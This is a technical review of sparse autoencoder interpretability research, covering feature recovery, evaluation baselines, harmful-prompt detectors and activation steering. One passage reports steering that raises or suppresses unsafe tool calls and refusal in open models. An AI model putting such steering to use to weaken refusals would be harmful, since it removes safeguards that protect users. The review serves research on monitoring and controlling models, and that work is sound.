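Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have to make up their own features to count how many an SAE finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features and built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct average number active (20), and compared each true feature with the latent closest to it in direction.

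They tested TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and two newer designs. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

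In the second test, features activated at more realistic frequencies, from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Differences in how often features appear explain much of the mismatch. In the team's distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features and still rebuild most of a typical activation. It also follows that the features TopK missed hardly ever appeared. Missing such rare features would hardly affect a summary of ordinary text, but it could rule out controlling a rare and dangerous behaviour.

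TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, because nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real model. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the advantage to TopK's strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active latents rose from 20 to 50.

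The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those of a language model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered the features best, and the other three matched them poorly despite high explained variance. But the main test has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, a higher density than in the team's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which use 80 to 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions. The test proves that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without recovering the right features, but it doesn't show what share of Gemma's features an SAE finds.

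Whether an SAE recovers the right features can even depend on how the data are scaled. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studied the last linear step of a network, which stretches some directions more than others. If it stretches one direction 100 times as much as another, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error after stretching as an equal error along the second. In a synthetic test with this ratio, the average similarity between true and learned directions was 0.506 when the SAE trained on the stretched data and 0.913 when the researchers undid the stretching first. Either version can be converted exactly into the other, so both contain the same information. When the researchers instead generated the features in the stretched space, undoing the stretching made recovery worse. Researchers could not tell from an accurate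 reconstruction in either version which one suits a real model.

### Scores that partly random SAEs can match

Researchers also judge SAEs by whether people can interpret the latents and use them. To test those measures, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with versions that kept one component at or near its random starting values:

- With a *frozen decoder*, every latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
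- With a *frozen encoder*, each latent takes its reading along a random direction, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity with the random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

The researchers used three tests besides reconstruction. To test interpretability, they scored automatically generated labels, much as Cunningham and colleagues had, but they measured how accurately each label predicted which of 100 passages activated the latent. For sparse probing, they measured how well a classifier could detect a concept, such as sentiment, from a single latent. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either of these tests. For causal editing, they transferred latent values from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checked whether the model now gave Japan as the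 country Paris is in but still gave French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

In the paper's main comparison, partly random SAEs score close to trained ones on all three tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures don't all come from the same baseline. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents.

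| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. Across all the layers and models in the team's significance tests, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

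The baseline that does best on editing is also less random than its name suggests. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. A soft-frozen latent must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature, so it can learn a good deal. Raising the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers that 0.6 to about 0.3, yet the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so even latents that stay very close to random directions can do well on this test.

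Another weakness of the editing test is that an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the intended fact but preserve all the others. At one layer of Llama 3 8B, one type of frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance, averaged over three runs, but still scored 0.485, so the test barely separated it from the trained SAE, which scored 0.527.

These results are strong evidence that a high score doesn't prove that latents match features, because SAEs with largely random directions can get similar scores. They don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of current evaluation methods and recommend that developers of new SAEs report the same baselines with their results.

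### SAEs as detectors

Researchers can test whether latents help with a practical task without settling whether they are the true features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether SAE latents help detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on prompts that included some jailbreaks, then tested them on other datasets with different jailbreaks. They expected a detector built on a few SAE latents to work well on the new datasets, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

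An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations detected harmful prompts better than detectors built on SAE latents. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on new data, where the score is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Detectors that used a single latent failed to fit even the training data. Detectors that used about 20 latents fitted it but did distinctly worse than the probe on new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

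The reconstructions themselves were missing some of the information. Linear probes that Smith and colleagues trained on the output of a Gemma Scope SAE performed worse than probes trained on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on new data. A developer who checked the SAE only on familiar data would have missed nearly all of this loss.

The team suspected a combination of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly at this task. The SAE may also lack some relevant features or have learned distorted versions of them, which better training might fix. The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of this experiment and negative results from other groups.

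Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same across 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to one task. Kantamneni and Engels explain the method in a post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. For each dataset, the team picked the best of several standard classifiers on validation data and measured its accuracy on test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE-based classifiers added to the candidates. Any improvement would show what SAEs add for someone who already has the standard tools.

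Using SAEs did not consistently improve classification, even in conditions chosen to favour them: very little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data from a different source. SAE classifiers that could use every token in a text beat classifiers that saw only the last token on 19.6% of datasets, but they beat a standard classifier that could also use every token on only 8.7%.

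Newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better than older ones at the same sparsity, but they didn't detect concepts significantly better. This is the most direct evidence that improving reconstruction doesn't necessarily improve performance on a task that people care about.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Both tests involved concepts that the researchers had already chosen and labelled. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post argued that even an ideal SAE might lose in such tests, because the model may not represent the chosen concept as one feature, or not at the layer being tested. A standard classifier can instead combine any number of weak clues. On this view, SAEs are mainly useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Another commenter accepted that discovery was a separate use, but replied that SAEs are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's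 own concepts instead of the ones people want.

There is some evidence that SAEs can help researchers discover flaws in their data. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for telling harmless prompts from harmful ones seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team corrected this and other flaws before training its detectors, which probably helped the linear probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical. They later found the same kinds of problems using ordinary probes, but Kantamneni and Engels said SAEs made the work considerably easier.

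A poor result also doesn't reveal which part of the method failed. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four possible limits, and much of the evidence fits one of them:

- The representation may be wrong for the job. The chosen layer may not contain the concept, or the model may spread it over several dimensions instead of a single direction.
- The sparsity rule may be wrong, as when TopK recovers most features with 20 active latents and few with 50.
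- The training data may contain too few examples. Sampling more text about rare concepts can help.
- The encoder may choose a poor combination of latents. When Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower search, unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear remainder hardly changed.

More data or computation might solve the last two problems, but training the same kind of SAE for longer will not help if the representation is wrong.

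Gaps in a latent's coverage also matter less for discovery than for control. A latent for question marks can expose a flawed dataset even if it misses some questions. But clamping a latent to zero to suppress a behaviour changes nothing on tokens where the latent is already zero, so the behaviour will continue there if another latent has absorbed it.

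## Does reconstruction error weaken steering, and does steering with autoencoder features beat simpler methods?

Reconstruction error does not directly damage the model if the software adds it back after the edit, as Templeton and colleagues did when they clamped latents in Claude. SAE steering has still done poorly against simple alternatives, mostly because of which latents researchers pick and what those latents do to the output.

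### Where the error goes

Write e for the reconstruction error, so that x = x̂ + e, and suppose that an operator changes the latents' strengths from fᵢ to gᵢ. The edited reconstruction is

x̂ + (g₁ − f₁)d₁ + (g₂ − f₂)d₂ + … = x − e + (g₁ − f₁)d₁ + (g₂ − f₂)d₂ + …

If this vector replaces the activation, the model gets the intended change but loses the whole of e, even on tokens where the edit changes nothing. Adding e back gives

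x + (g₁ − f₁)d₁ + (g₂ − f₂)d₂ + …

This is the original activation plus the change in each latent times its decoder direction. The error cancels exactly, however large it is.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, x was (4, 3, 0.5). The SAE with the L1 penalty gave latent 1 a strength of 3 and rebuilt x as (3, 2, 0), leaving an error of (1, 1, 0.5).

| Edit | Vector the model receives | Difference from x |
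|---|---|---|
| None, reconstruction replaces x | (3, 2, 0) | (−1, −1, −0.5) |
| Latent 1 set to 10, reconstruction replaces x | (10, 2, 0) | (6, −1, −0.5) |
| Latent 1 set to 10, error added back | (11, 3, 0.5) | (7, 0, 0) |
| Latent 1 set to 0, error added back | (1, 3, 0.5) | (−3, 0, 0) |

If the software adds the reconstruction error back, raising latent 1 from 3 to 10 adds 7 along the first direction and changes nothing else, as intended. Two SAEs that give a latent the same strength and direction therefore produce the same steered activation, even if one explains half the variance and the other 99%. Adding a fixed αdᵢ uses only the latent's direction, so the software never runs the SAE to produce a reconstruction.

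Leaving out the reconstruction error can worsen a model's predictions even without steering. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda reported that replacing activations in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, with an SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06.

In the last row of the table, setting latent 1 to zero should remove everything along its direction, but 1 of the original 4 units remains. Shrinkage had made the SAE underestimate the feature, so the missing unit was in the error, and adding the error back restored it. A latent that stays off when its feature is present would leave even more behind. An inaccurate SAE can therefore weaken *suppression* even though the error cancels. Discarding the error would remove the leftover unit, along with everything else the SAE missed.

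Error can also get into the steering vector itself. Suppose a researcher passes two contrasting activations, x₊ and x₋, through an SAE and subtracts one reconstruction from the other. The result is

x̂₊ − x̂₋ = (x₊ − x₋) − (e₊ − e₋)

so the rebuilt vector lacks whatever part of the contrast the SAE failed to capture. Conmy and Nanda tried this with "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". They measured how often the steered model used wedding-related words and how much the vector raised its loss on ordinary text. The rebuilt vector gave a notably worse trade-off at medium strengths and a slightly better one at small and large strengths.

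Picking latents by hand did more harm. When Conmy and Nanda kept only the latents that looked relevant, the vector became much worse. Some latents from the negative sentence turned out to matter, for reasons they couldn't explain. For anger, however, a single latent steered better than the full contrast vector from earlier work. That latent supplied 16% of the total latent strength on the token they examined.

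### What adding the error back cannot repair

If the autoencoder has no latent for a feature, the operator has nothing to clamp. The feature's contribution remains in the reconstruction error e, which the edit leaves unchanged, so the model keeps using it.

A latent may also point partly towards an unrelated feature, as hedging latents do, so clamping it moves the activation along both the intended feature and the unrelated one. The SAE can still reconstruct activations well despite this flaw, because other latents can compensate for the unrelated component. Clamping changes one latent and leaves the others unchanged, so they don't compensate for that component during steering.

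A latent's label may also be wrong. Even an accurate label describes when the latent activates, which may not match what happens when someone increases its activation. Later layers may not respond to the latent's direction, or may respond differently depending on the prompt.

### How SAEs compare with simpler methods

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the main benchmark for comparing steering methods. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, taken from Neuronpedia's labels for the Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, a method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to 10 ordinary instructions. The team tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best using half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

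A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any question makes the whole score zero. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and the lowest possible score above zero is 1. The table gives averages over the four layers. Concept detection uses a different scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

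| Method | What changes the model | Concept detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction written by another language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Small trained additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
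| SAE | The latent whose label named the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent reselected | The latent that best detected the concept in labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | The direction of a trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Every non-zero answer scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most one in six SAE-steered answers scored above zero on all three questions. Prompting beat SAE steering in 94.5% of comparisons. A plain difference of means also beat SAE steering, but it scored low too.

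Reconstruction error can't explain the result, because Wu and colleagues added each latent's direction to the original activation. Wrong labels may explain part of it. The test concepts came from the SAE's own labels, so a wrong label counts only against the SAE. If a latent labelled "legal terms" promotes formal language in general, steering with it will fail the test, while a prompt can still tell the model to use legal terms. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels lean towards individual words and miss abstract concepts, and that this accounts for at least some of the poor performance.

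The benchmark also tests a narrow kind of control, which is getting a model to bring up a topic. Developers are more likely to want less flattery or fewer harmful answers, and a method's score on inserting topics may not predict how well it reduces either.

### Why detecting a concept isn't enough

Choosing latents by how well they detected a concept raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering score didn't improve. The linear probe was also one of the worst steering methods, despite being among the best detectors. A good detector may respond to something that correlates with the concept but doesn't affect what the model writes.

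Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked at what happens between the edit and the output. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, takes one latent and up to 64 contexts in which it is active. In each context it compares the model's logits (the scores from which it calculates next-token probabilities) with and without the latent:

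effect = logits without the latent − logits with it

Removing latent i changes the activation by −fᵢdᵢ, so the change at the edited layer always points in the same direction. If the effects on the logits point in different directions, the later layers must cause the difference.

The team tested three SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. One group of latents came from a task about which country a city is in, so we might expect their meanings to be fixed. The other group came from tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a rule given in the prompt. A copying latent has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the logits can't stay the same.

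Very few latents in either group had a consistent direction of effect. In the three SAEs, only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 city latents with enough data did. Among the latents from copying and similar tasks, 3 of 239 did. Between 14% and 36% of the city latents had effects with some simpler structure, usually a combination of several directions. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Inconsistent latents can still strongly affect a model's answers. Hoang and colleagues switched off nine latents together in a task where the model had to find the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. Accuracy on questions that the model had previously answered correctly fell from 100% to 18.4%. Switching off nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The nine latents clearly contributed to the answer, but an operator could not use this result to predict which words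 they would promote in a new prompt.

These results make steering look slightly worse than it is. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge could promote "fog" in one sentence and "toll" in another, so that its effects on individual tokens point in different directions, and still keep the model on the subject. The experiments also removed latents at their natural strengths, whereas steering usually amplifies them well beyond that, and covered only one layer of one small model. But if the same latent can push the output in many directions, success on a few prompts is weak evidence that an edit will work on the next one.

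### Choosing latents by their effects

If activity is a poor guide, researchers can test what each latent does and keep the ones that work. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first checked whether SAEs with more interpretable latents steer better even without such testing. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by testing automatically generated labels, much as Korznikov and colleagues did, and scored steering with the AxBench method.

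The two scores were only weakly related, with a Kendall's tau of 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). Kendall's tau measures how consistently two scores rank pairs of SAEs in the same order. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. At 0.298, the more interpretable SAE of a pair is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among the least sparse, though each of those groups contained only 15 SAEs.

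To choose latents directly, Wang and colleagues amplified one at a time and measured how much the model's confidence changed. They defined token confidence over the k most likely next tokens as

C = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ) ÷ k

and looked for latents that changed C most in either direction. They compared this with the *output score*, a 2025 measure by Dana Arad and two co-authors that also favours latents with a clear effect on the output. Both filters raised the steering score considerably.

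| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the scores in this table rise by only 41%, 37% and 13%. Some of that gain may also come from trying several groups of latents and keeping the best for each SAE.

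Wang and colleagues also reported that the link between interpretability and steering vanished after selection. But their figure of −0.069 relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to the steering score after selection. An SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the figure doesn't show that interpretability is useless once the weak latents are removed.

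Selection raises the average partly by dropping concepts, which is the larger problem for control. The remaining concepts can still show that SAEs contain some good steering directions, but an operator who wants to reduce deception can't target a different concept just because it has a responsive latent.

Testing every candidate is also slow, so in *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the SAE's weights alone how strongly a latent would need to be steered. They took latents associated with refusal and found the smallest strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents whose decoder directions had many close neighbours generally needed less strength. The strongest rank correlation, −0.546, came from 73 latents in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The method could roughly rank latents by difficulty but could barely predict the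 actual strength needed.

The proposed explanation is that steering along one direction also pushes along the directions that overlap with it, which helps when they also promote refusal. Much of the effect of an easily steered latent may therefore come from nearby latents, which is a drawback if they also affect other behavior. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work. In layer 36 of the same model, 46 of 100 latents did not reach the target at any strength tested.

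### How much do better labels help?

The most direct reply to AxBench is *Steering LLMs?* by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), who replaced the automatic labels with human ones. They used the tags that people give their own posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latents and tags. To steer Gemma 2 9B, they clamped each latent and added the reconstruction error back.

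On several of the site's forums, SAE steering now matched the LoRA score from AxBench. It still scored lower than prompting, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

Some of the improvement probably comes from the new labels being easier. Prompting scores rose as well, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. It is easier to work "baseball" into an answer than a long, automatically generated description of a latent. This also weakens the comparison with LoRA, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts and the new ones might be easier for it too.

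However, easier labels don't seem to explain the whole gain. On the concept rating alone, the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed, which suggests that the new labels describe the latents' effects more accurately. A ceiling effect could account for some of this, since prompting can't score above 2. The stronger evidence is that selected latents still steered better than randomly chosen ones when every latent kept its original Neuronpedia label, so selection helps even without new labels. The experiment doesn't show how much of the total gain comes from selection and how much from the new labels.

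Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate strength for each latent, and say that AxBench used one strength for all latents. But in AxBench, Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so choosing a separate strength is unlikely to explain the gap.

Their main tests used very sparse SAEs, with about 10 latents active per token. In a side experiment, switching to less sparse SAEs, which normally reconstruct activations more accurately, made little difference to steering. The cancellation argument predicts this, although the two sets of SAEs also have different latents.

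The scoring can be generous or harsh. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with an "alcohol" latent answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. Few operators would want this answer, but it scored 1.5 out of 2. A latent for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, which few operators would want either, and this scored zero on whether it included the concept.

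Jørgensen and Hansen also tried the method on another model, Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs, but couldn't steer it well. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage", more useful for checking what a latent represents than for running a product.

### Prompts, and steering without SAEs

An attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude on Llama 3.1 8B, using an Eiffel Tower latent from a different set of SAEs, had more success. With simple addition at its best strength, the steered model scored about 0.44 on the AxBench scale, compared with 1.67 when a system prompt told the model to mention the tower in every answer. Clamping the latent and penalizing repeated words helped, and steering eight latents at once added little, but the system prompt still scored higher. Steering worked only in a narrow range of strengths, around half the length of a typical activation. The model rarely mentioned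 the tower when steering was weaker, and its answers became repetitive nonsense when steering was stronger.

Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so prompting has an advantage over steering on any request that is easy to put into words. Jørgensen and Hansen say this arguably makes the comparison unfair, but accept that it matters for most practical uses. An operator choosing between prompting and steering has no reason to discount the advantage that training gives prompts.

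Adding a single direction to the residual stream can steer a model much better than SAE latents do. ReFT-r1 steers this way, and on Gemma 2 2B it averaged 0.57, against 0.71 for prompting and 0.16 for SAE latents. Wu and colleagues trained its direction on examples of the desired output, whereas an SAE learns its directions by reconstructing activations. ReFT-r1's drawback is that someone has to name the concept and produce the examples first (144 per concept in AxBench, half of them showing the concept).

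In a 2026 study in *Science*, Daniel Beaglehole and three co-authors extracted concept vectors without SAEs for hundreds of concepts and found that larger models were easier to steer. AxBench shows no such trend between its two models. From Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, the score for difference of means stayed at about 0.24 and ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52, while prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07. Prompting's lead grew with model size in this comparison, but two small models are too few to contradict a broader study.

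## Why does steering one behaviour change others?

Researchers often attribute the side effects of steering to *entanglement*, meaning that changing the model's internal representation of one behaviour also changes others. This can happen because the directions that represent different behaviours overlap, because the examples used to build the steering vector differ in more than the intended behaviour, or because later layers transform the edit. Steering can also push activations outside their usual range or alter what the model stores about the conversation. Fixing one of these causes often leaves the others in place.

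### Overlapping directions

Suppose that later layers read some other feature by taking the dot product of the activation with a direction u. If u and the steering vector v both have length one, adding αv changes that reading by

(x + αv) · u − x · u = α(v · u)

and v · u is the cosine of the angle between them. At a cosine of 0.2, adding 8 units along v moves the reading along u by 1.6.

Chance produces much smaller overlaps. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the same edit would move a random feature's reading by about 0.13. Among a million random directions, the one closest to v would have a cosine of about 0.08 with it. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore almost certainly not due to chance. For example, refusing a request and judging it dangerous might share part of a direction because they usually occur together, or because the model uses one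 to compute the other.

Sparse steering vectors, which have only a few components, are one remedy, but they help only if the components are meaningful, as SAE latents are supposed to be. The operator can then drop the components for topic or formatting, although it is hard to tell which ones to drop, as Conmy and Nanda found with their wedding vector. Sparsity alone doesn't reduce chance overlap, since a vector with ten non-zero entries has the same typical cosine with a random direction as a vector with 4,096.

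A null-space constraint removes the overlap directly. The operator chooses directions to protect and subtracts from v the part that lies along them, so the edit no longer changes their readings. The price is a longer edit. If v has a cosine of c with a single protected direction, moving the reading along v by 8 units now takes an edit of length

8 ÷ √(1 − c²)

At a cosine of 0.2, that is 8.2, hardly any extra. At 0.9, it is 18.4. Protecting 2,048 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would raise it to about 11.3. The constraint requires little extra for features that are already nearly separate, but much more for closely related ones, which are the most likely to need it.

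Steering with a list of things to protect covers only what the operator thought to include. *AlphaSteer* (2025), a null-space method for refusal, needs no list because it estimates the protected space from activations on harmless requests. Its edit is therefore close to zero on similar requests, but a harmless request unlike any in that sample has no such protection.

### Contrast data that capture something else

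A steering vector can also change a second behaviour because the examples used to build it didn't separate the two. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, ran into this possibility with models that can call tools, such as functions for filtering job candidates or changing system settings. They wanted a direction for *unsafe* tool calls. For each harmful request in their construction set, they recorded the activation at the last input token, sampled four responses, and calculated the fraction z that contained an unsafe call. The direction is an average of the activations, weighted by how far each fraction is from the mean:

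d ∝ average of (z − z̄)x

If the mean is 0.25, a request with two unsafe responses out of four gets a weight of +0.25, and a request with no unsafe responses gets −0.25. The team calculated this average separately for five languages and added the results.

They then fitted the direction again, replacing "unsafe call" with "any tool call", which includes simple lookups. The two directions were almost the same, with cosines of 0.997 in Qwen3.5-9B, 0.9997 in Ministral-3-8B and 0.995 in Llama-3.1-8B. A null-space constraint that projected out the any-call direction would therefore leave only about 8%, 3% and 10% of the original vector's length.

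The harm direction and the tool-calling direction both come from the same set of harmful requests. Their overlap makes it look as though the team found a direction for using tools and labelled it as harm, but Bonás and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish a general tool-calling direction that applies to harmless tasks. When every request is harmful, a response that calls a tool will often be unsafe, so the two labels will mostly agree whatever the model represents.

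Their test on legitimate tasks supports the caution. On 914 tasks that require a tool, Llama-3.1-8B made a call in 911 before steering and in 903 when steered away from unsafe calls. The same edit cut its unsafe calls on harmful requests from 69.5% to 42.8%. If the edit suppressed tool calls in general, it should have reduced calls on the legitimate tasks much more. But those tasks can't be done without a tool, which strongly favours making a call, so tasks where a call is optional would be a harder test.

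The number of correct answers on the legitimate tasks fell from 834 to 811. The edit turned 35 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right, so it affected 47 answers, about twice the net loss of 23.

In a control experiment on Llama-3.1-70B, a direction built from *shuffled* labels raised unsafe calls by 46.5 percentage points, whereas the real direction, mapped across from the 8B model, raised them by 27.5. Random directions changed the rate by at most 1.6 points in the larger models. Shuffled labels contain no information about safety, but the resulting vector is still a combination of real activations, and that may be enough to disrupt refusal. The fact that a steering vector changes the target behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it represents that behaviour.

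The obvious remedy is to build the vectors by contrasting unsafe tool calls with safe ones. This takes more examples, and unsafe ones can be scarce. Only 28 of the 700 Qwen3.5-9B responses used to build the vectors contained an unsafe call. Bonás and colleagues found twice as many by taking the labels from a 4-bit compressed copy of the model. Vectors built from those labels worked about as well in the original model, with effects that differed by at most 1.8 points. This method doesn't work for every model, since compression made Llama-3.1-8B's calls safer. More examples of the same kind would also still not separate unsafe calls from calls in general.

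### Later layers change the edit

Cosine is symmetric, so if overlap at the edited layer were the whole story, steering A would affect B exactly as much as steering B affects A. Later layers can break this symmetry. Suppose that A and B point at right angles, and that the layers after the edit calculate

final A = A
final B = B + 0.5A

Adding 8 units of A raises the final B by 4, while adding 8 units of B leaves A unchanged. For example, a model might infer from an insult that the speaker is angry, but not infer an insult from anger. No constraint based on angles at the edited layer would catch this, because the angle between A and B is already 90 degrees there.

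*PRISM* reports a related asymmetry. In Qwen3.5-9B, a direction estimated from Spanish prompts raised unsafe calls on Portuguese prompts by 87.4 points, but the Portuguese direction raised them on Spanish prompts by only 61.6. The layer, the steering strength and the cosine between the two directions were the same in both cases. However, this comparison involves one behaviour in two languages, not two different behaviours. Each figure also comes from about 160 pairs of responses to 40 scenarios, so noise could explain part of the gap.

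Across models, too, closer alignment didn't mean larger effects. Of the three smaller models, Ministral-3-8B had the most closely aligned directions, with an average cosine of 0.90 between languages, but the smallest effects. However, the team also steered it much less strongly. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction increased unsafe calls about half as much when the team applied it in another language.

Later layers transform an edit, and because those layers are nonlinear, the transformation varies with the prompt, as Hoang and colleagues found when they removed SAE latents. This problem has no geometric fix. An operator can measure how each edit affects the behaviours that matter, which takes many test prompts, or make the edit late enough that few layers remain to transform it.

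*PRISM* gives the second option a little support. The team steered Llama-3.1-70B just before its last layer, and accuracy on legitimate tool tasks changed by at most 0.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B had five layers left after the edit, and it lost 1.2 points when steered towards unsafe calls and 2.5 when steered away from them. The models also differ in size, so the position of the edit may not explain the difference.

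### Activations outside their usual range

A model's later layers learned to process the activations that occur in training, and steering can produce activations unlike any of them. *PRISM* expresses steering strength in units of σ, a robust estimate of how much activations normally vary along a reference direction, so a strength of 8 moves every activation by about eight standard deviations.

| Model | Strength (σ) | Change in unsafe calls (points) | Change in accuracy on legitimate tool tasks (points) |
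|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +8 | +76.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4 | +19.7 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4 | −26.5 | −2.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | +1 | +6.3 | +0.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.25 | −6.0 | −0.4 |

The larger pushes generally lowered accuracy more, but the losses are small partly because Bonás and colleagues rejected any strength that lowered accuracy by more than five points on a separate validation set. The accuracy tasks were all in English. Language models judged which calls were unsafe, and no human checked their judgments. In Llama-3.1-70B, the estimated reduction in unsafe calls ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge.

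Adding a long steering vector can weaken unrelated features, even those at right angles to it. Most current models apply RMSNorm before every attention block and MLP. RMSNorm rescales each activation to a standard length by dividing it by its root mean square, then multiplies each entry by a fixed weight. A long steering vector makes the whole activation longer, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it. The table uses an activation of length 13, takes 13 as the standard length, and leaves out the fixed weights.

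| Edit | Activation | Length | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 12) | 13 | (3, 4, 12) |
| Add 8 along the first axis | (11, 4, 12) | 16.8 | (8.5, 3.1, 9.3) |
| Rotate within the first two axes | (5, 0, 12) | 13 | (5, 0, 12) |

Adding 8 along the first axis lowers the third entry from 12 to 9.3, even though the edit did not change that entry directly. The last row shows the remedy that Vu and Nguyen (2025) proposed in *Angular Steering*. They choose a plane that contains the feature direction and rotate the part of the activation in that plane, keeping its length fixed. The part perpendicular to the plane stays the same, both before and after rescaling.

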